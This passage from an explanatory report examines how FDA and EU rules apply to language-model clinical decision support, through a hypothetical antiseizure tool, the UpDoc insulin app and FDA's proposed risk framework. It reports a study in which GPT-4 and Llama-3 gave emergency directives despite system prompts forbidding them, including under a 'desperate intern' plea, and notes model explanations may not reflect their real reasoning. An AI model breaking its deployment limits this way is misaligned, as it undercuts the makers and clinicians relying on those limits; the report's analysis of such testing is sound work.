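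Under Criterion 2, the 2022 guidance covered information that clinicians normally exchange in conversation about a patient. The FDA now also accepts other information if "well-understood and accepted sources", such as guidelines or peer-reviewed studies, support its relevance. A published epilepsy guideline clearly qualifies. Learned memory is more doubtful because the FDA expects medical information that is not about the patient to be independently verified and supported by evidence, and nobody has verified the rule that the tool at hospital A inferred from a temporary lamotrigine shortage. The FDA hasn't ruled on such stored lessons, but a company that relies on them has a weaker claim to the exclusion.

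Criterion 3 covers only advice to professionals, so software that makes recommendations to patients or their carers remains a device. The advice must also leave the decision to the professional. The FDA accepts a list of options, including a ranked one, but not a "specific preventive, diagnostic, or treatment output or directive". In 2022 it interpreted this to exclude any software that gave a single answer instead of a list, or that gave a risk score for a particular disease.

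The FDA now does not intend to enforce device requirements for software that gives a single recommendation, provided that only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other criteria. Its examples include software that recommends a particular antibiotic, drafts a treatment plan for cognitive impairment, or gives a single diagnosis when the alternatives are highly improbable. *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice*, a commentary by the law firm Cooley, describes such software as potentially "non-device", but the FDA's text is narrower. Gonzalez and Newberger explain that the software still fails Criterion 3 and that the FDA has chosen not to regulate it. The agency could reverse that choice without a change in the statute.

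The relaxation may not help the antiseizure tool. Lamotrigine and carbamazepine are both appropriate for the man with newly diagnosed focal seizures, so a tool that names only one of them is a device. Its maker could avoid this by presenting both. At hospital C, however, the local prompt restricts recommendations to drugs in the pharmacy, which may leave only one option for some patients. The FDA doesn't say whether a drug counts as the only appropriate option when the others are out of stock, and Covington points out that the agency has not defined "clinically appropriate." A line a hospital adds to the prompt could therefore affect whether the product qualifies.

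Under the new policy, for example, software may take a radiologist's written findings and draft a summary with a specific diagnostic recommendation, which the radiologist then reviews and finalises. It may not analyse the image or draw on unverified sources. In *LLMs in radiology may find opening in updated FDA guidance*, Carey interviewed Bill Lotter of the Dana-Farber Cancer Institute, who said the FDA would previously have regulated this function and that the change "opens the door for many LLM use cases". Lotter also mentioned the risk that a clinician doesn't catch a model's wrong recommendation.

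### Can a clinician review a language model's reasoning?

For a product to meet Criterion 4, the FDA recommends that the company state its purpose, users and patients, and the data it needs. The company should also describe in plain language how it developed and tested the algorithm, including the data it used and the results of clinical studies. With each recommendation the product makes, the clinician should see the relevant facts about the patient and a warning about missing or unexpected data. At hospital C, the clinician would see a notice that the tool had found no kidney results.

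The FDA asks for less technical detail in the 2026 version. It lets a company summarise its general approach at a level that suits the user, and warns against information overload. National Law Review's *Ringing in the New Year with Digital Health* (2026) concludes that developers may now have more ways to satisfy the criterion. They may also use methods other than those the FDA recommends, provided that the clinician can still review the basis independently.

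Whether a language model can meet this standard depends on what counts as the basis for a recommendation. The FDA doesn't ask clinicians to follow a calculation through billions of weights, which nobody can do, and its guidance allows for complex and proprietary software. For example, the FDA considers a tool outside the device definition if it lists treatments for kidney failure, identifies the guideline behind them, shows how the patient matches the guideline's criteria, and reports missing data. A language model that retrieves an epilepsy guideline and quotes the relevant passage beside the relevant facts from the record could give a neurologist much the same material to check.

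But a language model also generates its explanation as text, which may not reflect what led to the answer. The antiseizure tool might cite a guideline when its choice came from a stored lesson or a pattern in its training text. The neurologist can judge whether the cited passage supports the drug, but cannot tell whether the model would have chosen differently without the passage. *Comparative evaluation of multimodal large language models for diagnostic accuracy*, a 2026 study of children's heart tracings, identifies this opacity as an obstacle to auditing the models and holding anyone accountable for their answers.

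Two of the FDA's examples suggest that a vague explanation is not enough to keep a tool from being classed as a device. One tool suggests follow-up after a mammogram, using an algorithm trained on 100,000 cases from ten sites. It is a device because its maker doesn't adequately disclose the inputs, the separation between development and test data, or the variables that most influenced each recommendation. The other tool, which ranks treatments for depression, is also a device because the clinician cannot read the full studies behind the ranking or see which of them best match the patient.

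A company that builds on another firm's foundation model can describe its own tests but may be unable to describe the model's training data. Judging by the FDA's examples, a tool that quotes guidelines and matches them to the patient has a reasonable case under Criterion 4, and a much stronger one than a tool that answers from its training alone. The FDA's favourable examples also assume that clinicians have enough time and training to assess the evidence, so an explanation that a neurologist at hospital A can assess may be insufficient for a general physician at hospital C.

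Clinicians may not read even a good explanation. The FDA is concerned about automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on an automated suggestion, which it says increases when people must act quickly. Cooley objects that the agency supports this point with a single 2004 paper published by an aeronautics institute. That is a fair criticism of the citation, but there are separate reasons to worry about overreliance on language models. *Applications of large language models in tumor boards*, a 2026 review of their use in meetings where specialists plan cancer care, cautions that a model's coherent and authoritative tone can give clinicians a false sense of security. Criterion 4 doesn't fully address this risk, because it concerns what the maker intends the software to make possible, and clinicians may still accept the advice without checking it.

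### When the question is urgent

The same kind of software can become a device when clinicians use it for urgent decisions. The FDA presumes that a clinician making an urgent decision lacks time to review the basis for a recommendation, so it does not consider software for critical, time-sensitive tasks to meet Criterion 4. In 2022, it treated urgency mainly as a reason for failing Criterion 3. The January 2026 revision moved the discussion to Criterion 4, and a correction on January 29 removed a leftover reference. The outcome for urgent tools did not change, and a sepsis alert, for example, remains a device function.

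The following pairs from the FDA's guidance show how similar functions can fall on different sides of the boundary.

| Subject | FDA does not intend to enforce device rules | FDA regulates the function as a device |
|---|---|---|
| Heart disease | Predicts the risk of future cardiovascular events | Predicts the risk of an event in the next 24 hours |
| Back pain | Recommends a care pathway for chronic low back pain | Recommends one for acute pain after an injury |
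| Risk of death | Estimates risk 90 days and one year after a lung transplant | Uses near real-time measurements to predict death in hospital and guide immediate care |
| Radiologist's findings | Drafts a summary with a diagnostic recommendation | Indicates whether to start a drug for a suspected stroke |

The FDA has not said how soon a predicted event must be for the prediction to count as urgent. Gonzalez and Newberger observe that software predicting a heart problem in the next 24 hours requires review, while software making a longer-term prediction may not.

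Users can often ask a language model any question, whereas a conventional risk calculator answers only the one it was built for. Suppose the antiseizure tool's maker describes it as being for planned clinic visits. A doctor could still ask it what to give a patient whose seizure has lasted ten minutes, which is an emergency. That question alone does not change the maker's intended use. But the FDA can infer intended use from a product's design, so the maker takes a legal risk if it lets the tool answer emergency questions.

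Weissman, Mankowitz and Kanter (2025), in *Unregulated large language models produce medical device-like output*, tested whether instructions could keep a model within the exclusion. They used the May and October 2024 versions of OpenAI's GPT-4 and Meta's Llama-3. They told each model that it was a decision support tool, without FDA authorisation, in an outpatient office. It could support a professional's decisions but must not replace or direct their judgement, and they specifically warned it against giving directives in time-critical situations. A longer version of the prompt added 48 examples from the FDA's 2022 guidance.

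The researchers wrote scenarios for cardiology, family medicine, immunology, neurology and psychiatry. In each, they asked first about preventive care and then about an emergency: cardiac arrest, sepsis, anaphylaxis (a severe allergic reaction), stroke or opioid overdose. Finally, they pleaded for help as a "desperate intern". They ran each scenario five times, so each percentage below comes from 25 answers. An answer counted as device-like if, for example, it gave a specific diagnosis or treatment in the emergency.

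| Request | GPT-4, short prompt | GPT-4, with examples | Llama-3, short prompt | Llama-3, with examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preventive care (final answer) | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Emergency | 100% | 100% | 52% | 52% |
| Plea from the intern | 80% | 68% | 36% | 76% |

The 48 examples did not change the overall rate of device-like advice in emergencies. Getting such advice did not require a trick, since GPT-4 gave it more often in response to the plain emergency question than to the intern's plea. With the short prompt, Llama-3 began some device-like answers about preventive care, then replaced them with a refusal.

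These findings cover 2024 models and two styles of prompt. Newer models may follow such instructions better, and Weissman and colleagues did not test other safeguards, such as a separate filter that blocks urgent questions. They also judged the answers without considering the developers' intent, so the results do not mean that GPT-4 or Llama-3 was legally a device. The results do show that a maker using those models could not rely on the prompt alone to stop a tool from giving emergency advice.

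Blocking such advice altogether has its own dangers. Some of the advice was to call emergency services, start resuscitation or give naloxone, which reverses an opioid overdose, and untrained bystanders are supposed to do these things too. Weissman and colleagues point out that the FDA has no category for software that advises bystanders. They judged all the models' suggestions clinically appropriate, but this is hard to reconcile with their report that Llama-3 suggested aspirin for anaphylaxis and opioid overdose, since aspirin treats neither.

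### General chatbots

Whether a general chatbot is a medical device depends on its developer's intended use, so a doctor does not make it one by asking it for a diagnosis. Penn LDI's *How AI's Growing Role in Nursing Raises Questions About Safety* reports that health care providers increasingly use general models for clinical decisions, and that these models would probably qualify as devices if their developers marketed them for that purpose. Penn LDI is the University of Pennsylvania health economics institute where Weissman is a fellow.

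The most contested products fall between general chatbots and clinical tools. In January 2026, OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health to help people understand test results and prepare for appointments, using health records they upload. OpenAI says the product is "not intended for diagnosis or treatment". In the Petrie-Flom Center's *Health AI Chatbots are Legally Medical Devices* (2026), Quincy Martin and Alex Peile argue that this disclaimer is not enough, because the FDA can also consider what a maker knows about how people actually use its product. OpenAI has acknowledged that people routinely ask its original model about their health, and Martin and Peile regard the lack of barriers against diagnostic use as a deliberate design choice.

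Their inference from missing barriers is open to doubt because it would apply to almost any general chatbot that answers medical questions, making the developer's stated purpose nearly irrelevant. The argument is stronger when the developer puts "Health" in the product's name and invites people to upload their records. If the FDA decided that the intended use of OpenAI's product included diagnosis, the exclusion for decision support would not apply, because the product's users are patients. According to Martin and Peile, the FDA was not regulating such chatbots as of May 2026. Covington notes that the January guidance doesn't address medical chatbots for clinicians either.

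### Clarification or deregulation?

Lawyers disagree about how much the January revision changed, and some read it as deregulation. Makary said the FDA was getting "out of the way" of decision support that doctors find useful, and Medmarc's *FDA Overhauls Guidance for Clinical Decision Support* concludes that the rewrite "significantly relaxes" the conditions. Gonzalez and Newberger see a push towards deregulation and question whether the agency has put innovation ahead of patient safety. They note that risk scores and suggested diagnoses can harm patients without proper validation, and they find it unusual that the FDA made such changes without asking for public comment.

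Others read the guidance as a clarification. Covington writes that it "does not represent a fundamental deregulatory shift", and Cooley calls the changes incremental. The FDA still regulates software that analyses images, advises patients or supports urgent decisions, and it has not changed its formal position that software that gives a specific directive fails Criterion 3.

Part of the disagreement comes from what the 2026 version is compared with. Critics of the 2022 version, including Senator Bill Cassidy, argued that it departed from the Cures Act. Scott Gottlieb, a former FDA commissioner, worried that developers would limit what their products could do to avoid regulation. On that view, the 2026 version is a partial return to what Congress wrote. But compared with practice over the previous three years, it is deregulation. Companies can now sell some risk scores and single recommendations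 that the FDA would earlier have expected to review. The change matters particularly for language models, which can easily produce a single recommendation in prose.

### What this means for a tool in many hospitals

A company could design the antiseizure tool to stay outside the device definition. The tool would give neurologists a ranked list of drugs, quote the guideline behind each one and report missing data. It would not use EEG signals or cover emergencies. If the tool met all four criteria, the company could install it at any number of hospitals without submitting evidence to the FDA. The agency would not require the company to validate the tool at any of them or monitor it as a device afterwards. The company could extend the tool to the children at hospital B on the same terms if the new use also met the criteria.

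Criterion 4 gives developers some reason to test their tools, because the FDA recommends that clinicians see validation results and can judge whether they apply to their own patients. But the agency sets no minimum performance for an excluded tool and does not ask for results from the hospital that will use it. A tool covered by the policy on single recommendations has the same freedom in practice, although it is still legally a device and the FDA could start enforcing the requirements.

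The FDA's August 2026 discussion paper, which proposes a two-axis framework for assessing risk, covers generative products that are devices. In its response, *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026), the U.S. Chamber of Commerce asked the agency not to apply the word "device" to software outside the statutory definition. If the boundary stays where it is, a hospital that buys an excluded tool will have to arrange its own checks or get them from the company by contract.

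## What evidence does the FDA ask for before such a tool is sold?

If the antiseizure tool counts as a device, its maker will usually have to send the FDA evidence before selling it. No FDA rule lists the tests that a language model must pass, so companies look at what the agency has accepted before. The FDA has authorised more than 1,200 AI-enabled devices according to the law firm Steptoe, and more than 1,240 according to American Hospital Association comments reported in RAPS's *Industry groups urge FDA to use existing controls to monitor AI-assisted devices*. Most of these devices analyse medical images, so they are poor precedents for a tool that reads notes and recommends drugs. The closest precedent is a diabetes app called UpDoc.

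### The UpDoc clearance

The FDA cleared UpDoc through the 510(k) route on December 23, 2025, 85 days after receiving the application. The company announced the clearance in June 2026. Steptoe reports that the company describes the app as the first FDA-cleared medical software to use "patient-facing large language models".

UpDoc helps adults with type 2 diabetes adjust their insulin at home. The FDA's *510(k) Substantial Equivalence Determination Decision Summary* describes a product with separate parts for conversation and dosing. A clinician first enters a treatment plan in a web portal, choosing the type of insulin, the starting and maximum doses, the target blood glucose range and the rule for adjusting the dose. The patient then reports glucose readings, meals, symptoms and doses taken by filling in fields or by talking or typing to a conversational agent. The software computes the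 next dose from the clinician's rule.

Suppose the plan adds two units of insulin whenever the average of three morning readings is above 130 mg/dL. A patient taking 20 units reports readings of 150, 155 and 160. The average is 155, so the app tells the patient to take 22 units. The dosing is deterministic, meaning the same readings under the same plan always produce the same dose. The app limits each adjustment to 20% unless the clinician chooses otherwise. If the patient mentions a symptom the plan doesn't cover, the app locks and tells the patient to seek medical attention.

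UpDoc's predicate was the d-Nav System, an older program that also calculates insulin doses for adults with type 2 diabetes. The FDA put both products in a Class II category for drug dose calculators, under a regulation originally written for lung-function calculators. The agency found that UpDoc and d-Nav have the same intended use, kinds of user and settings.

The FDA entered "Not applicable" for UpDoc's app under both non-clinical performance and clinical studies. UpDoc states in its summary, which the FDA (2025) published with the clearance letter, that it performed no clinical testing. It did submit software tests, a risk analysis and cybersecurity evidence. It also ran human factors studies, in which patients and clinicians tried the critical tasks to show that they could use the app without dangerous mistakes. The FDA expected the most demanding level of software documentation because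 a wrong insulin dose can seriously harm a patient.

The clearance includes a predetermined change control plan, which lets UpDoc make certain future changes without a new application. The FDA refers to six categories of change but lists only five, and UpDoc's summary also gives five:

- adjustments to default values and clinical definitions, such as how many glucose readings go into an average
- references to new insulin products
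- additional dosing features, such as sliding scales
- changes to the interface, including support for Spanish or Mandarin
- new ways of entering data, such as importing readings from another app

Every update must pass all of its automated tests, and imported readings must match manually entered ones exactly. Every change must also preserve the deterministic dosing logic, so the plan doesn't allow UpDoc to let a language model set doses. The plan doesn't cover replacing the language model either, so UpDoc would have to assess that change under the ordinary rules, which require a new application when a change could significantly affect safety or effectiveness.

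### Why UpDoc is a weak precedent

UpDoc's language model collects information and passes on instructions, but it doesn't decide the treatment. That is the main safety argument for UpDoc, and it would not apply to the antiseizure tool, whose model would choose the drug itself. The FDA's decision summary for UpDoc never mentions a language model and refers only to a "Conversation Service".

UpDoc's design still leaves some risk from the model. If a patient says "one hundred and fifteen" and the agent records 150, the dosing rule will compute a dose from the wrong number. UpDoc may well have tested for such errors, but the FDA's summary gives no error rate for spoken or typed entries, so someone designing a similar product can't tell from it how accurate the conversation had to be.

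The antiseizure tool would also have trouble finding a predicate. With d-Nav and UpDoc, the clinician selects the insulin and the software calculates how much to take. Software that reads a patient's history and selects a drug has a different purpose, so a company could hardly show that it is equivalent to a dose calculator. The tool would probably need the De Novo route. When the FDA grants a De Novo request, it can set special controls for the new type of device, including particular performance tests, and later products of that type must meet them. The first successful application could therefore do more than UpDoc has to settle what evidence the FDA requires for models that recommend treatments.

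UpDoc also provides little evidence about moving a tool between hospitals, because clinics that treat diabetes differently can handle those differences with a few settings whose effects are known. When hospital C adds a line to the antiseizure tool's prompt, nobody can calculate in advance how every recommendation will change.

Even UpDoc may not be a precedent. After the FDA published its discussion paper, MedTech Dive reported that no device on the market used generative AI "in a regulated way". This seems to conflict with the company's description of UpDoc, unless the phrase covers only products in which generative AI performs the medical function. On that reading, the antiseizure tool has no precedent. Steptoe expects later applicants to let the model make slightly more of the decision with each product.

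### How the FDA proposes to grade risk

The FDA's August 2026 discussion paper is its fullest account so far of how it might evaluate a model that makes recommendations. It contains 26 questions for the public. The FDA says the paper doesn't communicate its expectations for evidence in future applications or address whether the agency has the legal authority for everything under discussion. Covington expects the legal standard of evidence to stay the same for generative devices and the FDA to adapt familiar kinds of testing to them.

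The FDA would grade each function on two scales. The first is how independently the function acts. The least independent functions give information that doesn't point to a particular action, such as a score for the risk of heart disease. Functions at the second level direct someone towards an action, those at the third act under a clinician's supervision, and those at the fourth act alone. The second scale is how much harm could result from relying on a wrong output, from limited to severe.

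Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026), a detailed summary by a consultancy that prepares applications for device companies, gives several of the FDA's examples of low and high risk. Suggesting hydrocortisone for a poison ivy rash is low risk, while advising someone with chest pain whether to go to an emergency department is high risk, even though the software only provides information. Among functions that act alone, prescribing antibiotics for a confirmed streptococcal infection is less risky than starting an order for a clot-dissolving drug after a stroke.

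The FDA also counts advice on adjusting long-acting insulin, which UpDoc gives patients, among its high-risk examples. The agency still cleared UpDoc without a clinical study, presumably because a fixed rule computes the dose. If a language model chose the dose, the same advice would probably need much stronger evidence.

The antiseizure tool directs clinicians towards an action, and an error could have severe consequences. A poorly chosen drug may not stop a patient's seizures, and lamotrigine can cause a dangerous skin reaction if the dose rises too quickly. The grade may also depend on who uses the tool. Arnold & Porter reports that the FDA is considering whether functions for generalists carry different risks from those for specialists. If it decides that they do, the same recommendation could need more evidence for the general physicians at hospital C than for the neurologists at hospital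 A.

The FDA would judge how directive a function is by its substance, so adding "talk to your doctor" would not make it count as less directive. It would also consider how a long conversation might realistically develop, since a chatbot that starts by giving general information can end up telling someone what to do. The agency would also count sending every patient to an emergency department as an error, because unnecessary care also causes harm.

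Lenz compares the two scales to the standard risk analysis for devices, which combines the probability of harm with its severity. On this view, independence is a proxy for probability, because an error is more likely to reach the patient when nobody checks the output. But independence doesn't measure how often the tool is wrong. The antiseizure tool would get the same grade whether or not a hospital's record system supplied kidney results, although it would make more dosing errors without them. The grade is therefore useful for deciding how much testing a tool needs, but not for predicting how well it will perform at a particular hospital.

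### Benchmarking the configured product

The FDA models its testing, which it calls a competency-based approach, on how doctors are assessed. Medical schools and licensing boards can't examine a doctor on every possible case, so they test a range of abilities and then observe the doctor in supervised practice. The FDA's approach begins with benchmarking, in which testers run the product on large sets of prepared cases without involving patients.

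The FDA would assess the whole configured product, so the maker of the antiseizure tool couldn't rely on the medical exam scores the supplier published for its model. Those scores don't reflect the tool's prompt, documents or safeguards. The supplier could give the FDA confidential information about the model in a voluntary master file, but the maker would still have to prove that its product works.

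The FDA proposes ten elements for benchmarking, from which it would select according to the device's intended use and risk.

| Group | Element | What testers would examine |
|---|---|---|
| Safety | Escalation | Whether the device recognises emergencies promptly, without false reassurance or needless alarm |
| Safety | Scope | Whether manipulation or a long conversation draws it outside its intended use, and whether it refuses too much |
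| Safety | Uncertainty | Whether it is falsely confident about disputed or outdated information, and when it defers to a clinician |
| Clinical proficiency | Knowledge | Current guidelines, contraindications, drug interactions and special groups of patients |
| Clinical proficiency | Information gathering | Follow-up questions, the range of diagnoses considered, and settling on one too early |
| Clinical proficiency | Numbers | Doses adjusted for weight or kidney function, unit conversions and implausible values |
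| Clinical proficiency | Communication | Clarity, empathy, pressure on the user and encouragement of overreliance |
| Generalizability | Robustness | Consistency over repeated runs, rewordings, reordered inputs and long conversations |
| Generalizability | Subgroups | Performance across demographic groups, dialects, accents and levels of literacy |
| Agentic conduct | Multi-step tasks | Safe planning, detection of tool errors, and human approval before irreversible actions |

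The company would set its methods and pass marks before testing. For questions without a single correct answer, qualified judges independent of both the company and the model's developer would score the responses. A language model could also serve as a judge if it were independent of both.

Using a model as a judge would make large tests affordable, but a judge from another company could still make the same errors as the model it assesses. The two neurologists who reviewed the Ugandan epilepsy system found that its model leaned towards Western prescribing. A judge trained on similar text might lean the same way and approve the same unsuitable drugs. Innolitics recommends checking the judging model against a sample scored by people. For the antiseizure tool, those people would have to include clinicians who know which drugs are available at hospitals like C.

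The FDA also acknowledges that public benchmarks may be unrepresentative, now too easy to separate good systems from poor ones, or already in a model's training data. If the antiseizure tool's model had been trained on the questions and their answers, a high score would partly reflect memorisation. The agency is considering whether independent organisations could maintain test sets and run parts of the assessment. Shared tests would let reviewers compare products directly, but would need new cases to remain useful.

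### Confirming performance with clinicians and patients

Benchmarking may miss problems that arise from a hospital's workflow, its patients or the way clinicians use the advice. The FDA therefore proposes a stage of clinical confirmation. It would not require a prospective study, which follows patients forward from the start of the research, for every device. Innolitics lists five approaches in increasing order of rigour and exposure of patients:

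1. *Retrospective evaluation.* The company runs the tool on the real records of past patients, adding synthetic cases where data are scarce.
2. *Shadow deployment.* The company runs a silent trial on live cases.
3. *Standardised patient interactions.* Trained actors play patients, so that testers can repeat the same encounter.
4. *Clinician adjudication.* Clinicians judge the tool's output on real cases, sometimes without knowing where it came from.
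5. *A prospective study.* Researchers follow patients as the tool is used in their care, in some cases through a randomised trial.

For the antiseizure tool, a retrospective evaluation could show how often its recommendations matched past prescriptions. Independent neurologists could then judge the disagreements, since the tool might have been right in some of them. A shadow deployment would also test the tool in the live record system, but only a prospective study could show whether patients had fewer seizures when their doctors received the tool's advice.

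The FDA has not settled what standard a company should compare its tool with. Possible standards include the consensus of a panel of qualified clinicians and the performance of a median clinician in practice. An epilepsy tool could meet the second standard but not the first if it chose drugs better than the typical general physician at hospital C but much worse than a panel of epilepsy specialists. It could then help patients at hospital C while making prescribing worse at hospital A, so the comparison should reflect the clinicians who will use the tool.

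The number of cases is unsettled too. Suppose a company wants to show, with 95% confidence, that its tool makes a dangerous recommendation less than once in 1,000 cases. If the true error rate is *p* and the cases are independent, the probability of seeing no errors in *n* cases is

(1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>.

If a tool makes dangerous errors in 0.1% of cases (*p* = 0.001), the probability of seeing none falls to 5% at about 3,000 cases. The company would therefore need about 3,000 cases without a dangerous error to rule out a rate that high with 95% confidence. After 300 error-free cases, it could rule out only rates above about 1%. If those 300 cases came equally from hospitals A, B and C, each hospital's 100 cases could rule out only rates above about 3% there. A study large enough to support a national authorisation can thus be far too small to show that the tool is safe at each hospital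 in the study.

### Whether "generalizability" covers new hospitals

The FDA's proposed benchmarks seem to define generalisability more narrowly than research on clinical prediction does, where it usually includes performance at hospitals that didn't supply the development data. According to Innolitics, the two elements the benchmarks list under generalisability cover robustness to changes in the input and performance across subgroups of patients. Neither calls for a comparison between hospitals.

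The two elements would still catch some problems that arise when a tool moves. Rewording the same case could show whether the antiseizure tool depends on hospital A's note-writing style. Results by age would be relevant to hospital B, whose patients are children. But the sepsis studies found differences between hospitals that came from the mix of illnesses, how the condition was defined, and how quickly results reached the record. A tool can perform equally well for men and women, and for every accent, and still fail at a hospital that stores its laboratory results as scanned images.

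The antiseizure tool could pass the benchmark for numbers by lowering the levetiracetam dose for a test patient with poor kidney function, and still recommend full doses at hospital C, where it never receives kidney results. A better benchmark would include cases with missing results and require the tool to warn the clinician. Passing it would show that the tool handles missing data well, but the benchmark still wouldn't measure how often data go missing at hospital C.

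Clinical confirmation could fill much of this gap if the company ran it at hospitals that differ in patients, staff and record systems. However, the summaries by Innolitics, Arnold & Porter and Covington mention no minimum number of sites and no requirement to report results for each one. A shadow deployment at hospital A alone might therefore count as clinical confirmation in the general sense, while providing almost no evidence about hospital C. The principle of testing the product "as configured" would support a stricter approach, since a company that sells several configurations could reasonably have to test several. The FDA could ask for such testing in an individual review, but its proposed list of benchmarks doesn't include it.

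### Objections to the framework

*How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?* (Reuter, 2026) reports that the FDA received advice from patients, care providers and device companies. Several groups support grading by risk. The American Medical Association's *AMA outlines path forward for FDA oversight of genAI in medicine* calls for risk-based oversight, and the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, which represents businesses, describes the two scales as "a meaningful conceptual advance". Most of the Chamber's objections concern how the FDA would apply them.

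Companies and reviewers have no consistent way to place a device on either scale. The boundary between information and direction isn't obvious, so two companies might describe similar products differently. Directiveness is a matter of degree, and any precise boundary would be somewhat arbitrary, but the FDA would still have to decide how much evidence each application needs. The Chamber's request for worked examples from many areas of medicine is reasonable, and the pairs of examples in the FDA's guidance on decision support show that the agency can provide them.

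The Chamber also fears that a small difference in grading could make a large difference in cost, leading companies to design around the boundaries instead of reducing risk. The FDA has suggested that the evidence required could increase with risk, and a gradual increase would avoid sudden jumps. But Covington points out that the agency hasn't said what evidence each part of the grid would require, or how the grid relates to Classes I, II and III. Until it does, nobody can tell whether the fear is justified. The Chamber wants the grid to guide evidence and risk management without becoming a second classification system.

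The Chamber argues that the FDA shouldn't presume a tool is riskier just because its user is a patient. Software that suggests topics for a future appointment is much safer than software that tells someone to change a dose today. The FDA is concerned that patients are less able than clinicians to recognise a wrong answer. The two positions are compatible if the agency treats the user's knowledge as one factor and also considers whether a clinician will review the output before anyone acts on it.

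The Chamber objects to the word "competency", which it says implies human-like or general ability. It prefers tests of specific tasks, such as gathering information, identifying treatments and recognising when a patient needs urgent care. The practical difference may be small, because those tasks overlap heavily with the FDA's ten elements and the FDA would choose among the elements according to intended use. But the word could still mislead hospitals. A hospital can assume that a doctor who passes an examination has many untested abilities, such as noticing that a laboratory report is missing, but it can't safely assume the same of a language model.

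Law360's *FDA 'Competency' Take On AI Regs Sparks Legal Concerns* reports that some legal experts question the FDA's authority over devices that can perform a doctor's duties. US states license doctors and the FDA regulates products, so a federal assessment modelled on medical licensing could confuse the two roles. Lenz thinks the proposals for testing before sale appear to fit within existing processes. That seems right for benchmarks and clinical studies, which the FDA already accepts for other devices. The concern about authority is stronger for software that acts alone than for a tool that advises a neurologist.

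Lenz's main objection is that the FDA doesn't explain how a company should decide what counts as a passing result. Device engineers normally derive pass marks from a product's design requirements, but it is hard to write complete requirements for software that accepts almost any question and can answer in many ways. Comparing the tool with a panel or a median clinician helps set a pass mark, but it doesn't establish how many dangerous errors are acceptable when average performance is good. A single pass mark for overall accuracy would suit the antiseizure tool poorly, because many reasonable choices between lamotrigine and carbamazepine don't make up for one dangerous dose.

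For now, a company must settle these matters with the FDA case by case. Innolitics advises developers to use a Pre-Submission, a formal request for the agency's feedback, to agree on benchmarks, pass marks and the form of clinical confirmation before paying for a study. The FDA's individual decisions may shape policy well before it issues any guidance. Covington notes that the agency authorised its first predetermined change control plans around 2020, several years before Congress gave it explicit authority to do so.

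## How do regulators outside the United States treat the same tool?

In the European Union, the antiseizure tool would almost certainly be a medical device. American law excludes decision support from regulation when a clinician can independently review its basis, but EU law has no equivalent exclusion, so quoting a guideline beside each recommendation would not exempt the tool. Its maker would have to determine the tool's risk class and what evidence an outside assessor will accept.

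### When software is a device in the EU

The EU's Medical Device Regulation covers software that a manufacturer intends for a medical purpose, such as diagnosing, predicting or treating disease. The EU calls intended use "intended purpose" and determines it from the label, the instructions, the sales material and the manufacturer's own clinical evaluation. General-purpose software does not become a device just because a hospital uses it. The Regulation therefore does not cover a foundation model that its developer offers for no particular medical purpose, and the United States treats such a model in much the same way.

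MDCG 2019-11, the official guidance on software, adds a test of what the program does with data. A program that only stores, transmits or searches records does not count as a device, so a searchable library of epilepsy guidelines would not count. The antiseizure tool does more, because it combines a guideline with one patient's notes to recommend that patient's treatment.

The EU's Court of Justice decided a similar case in 2017, about Philips software that helped intensive care doctors prescribe drugs. France required a national certificate for prescribing software, and Philips argued that its CE mark was enough. The court held that software is a device if it uses a patient's own data to detect contraindications, drug interactions and excessive doses, even though it does not act directly on the body. It added that the device rules apply only to the modules of a program that have a medical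 purpose. The judgment concerned an older directive, but its reasoning fits the present definition. A tool that chooses the drug is more clearly a device than one that checks a doctor's choice.

### Rule 11 and the notified body

The Regulation classifies most software under Rule 11. Software that provides information for diagnostic or treatment decisions is in Class IIa, unless those decisions could cause serious harm. It is in Class IIb if they could cause a serious deterioration in someone's health or a surgical intervention, and in Class III if they could cause death or an irreversible deterioration in health. All other software is in Class I, except programs that monitor bodily processes.

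Decision support software therefore starts at Class IIa, so a notified body must assess it. Under the directive that applied until 2021, much of this software was in Class I, and manufacturers declared its conformity themselves.

MDCG 2019-11 turns the rule into a grid, which it adapts from a framework by an international forum of device regulators.

| What the output does | Critical condition | Serious condition | Non-serious condition |
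|---|---|---|---|
| Treats or diagnoses | III | IIb | IIa |
| Drives clinical management | IIb | IIa | IIa |
| Informs clinical management | IIa | IIa | IIa |

The grid resembles the two scales in the FDA's discussion paper, except that each cell already leads to a legal class.

The grid and the rule can still lead to different classes. Epilepsy is a serious condition, and a recommendation that a neurologist reviews arguably drives management, which would put the antiseizure tool in Class IIa. But Rule 11 refers to the harm that a decision may cause. Too low a dose can bring on prolonged seizures, and lamotrigine's skin reaction is occasionally fatal, so on a strict reading the tool could be in Class III. Class IIb seems the most likely result, although a notified body could reasonably disagree. If the maker extended the tool to emergencies, the condition would become critical, which would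 strengthen the case for a higher class.

In any of these three classes, the notified body audits the company's quality system and examines the technical file. For Classes IIa and IIb, it can sample files from a manufacturer's range, but a company with a single product should expect that product to be examined.

The process can be slow and expensive. *Medical devices*, a briefing from the European Parliament's research service (Amand-Eeckhout, 2026), reports that an official evaluation found unnecessary costs and administrative bottlenecks in the present system. New rules on notified bodies' quotations and timelines will not apply to contracts signed before February 25, 2027, according to the law firm Morgan Lewis (2026). Notified bodies doubt they have the staff to comply with the new rules.

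### What clinical evaluation demands

Every device in the EU needs a clinical evaluation, a planned and continuing review of clinical data on whether the device is safe and performs as the manufacturer intends. For software, the guidance document MDCG 2020-1 divides the evidence into three parts.

*Valid clinical association* means that the output has an accepted link to the patient's condition. The antiseizure tool's maker could cite guidelines and trials to show that seizure type, age and kidney function are sound grounds for choosing a drug and dose. *Technical performance* means that the software reliably turns its inputs into the right output, for instance by reading a kidney result correctly and lowering the dose. *Clinical performance* means that the output is useful for the intended patients when the intended users apply it. A match with past prescriptions would be weak evidence of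 clinical performance.

The Regulation generally requires a clinical investigation, a study of the device in people, for Class III devices. For Classes IIa and IIb, the manufacturer can often rely on retrospective data, published studies or data on an equivalent device. The maker of the antiseizure tool would find equivalence hard to show. It would need enough access to the other product's data to compare how the two work, and a competitor is unlikely to reveal its prompt, documents or model.

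The EU sometimes accepts non-clinical tests alone, as the FDA did for the insulin app UpDoc, but the manufacturer must explain in its clinical evaluation why clinical data would not be appropriate. This would be much easier to justify for UpDoc's fixed dosing rule than for a model that chooses the drug.

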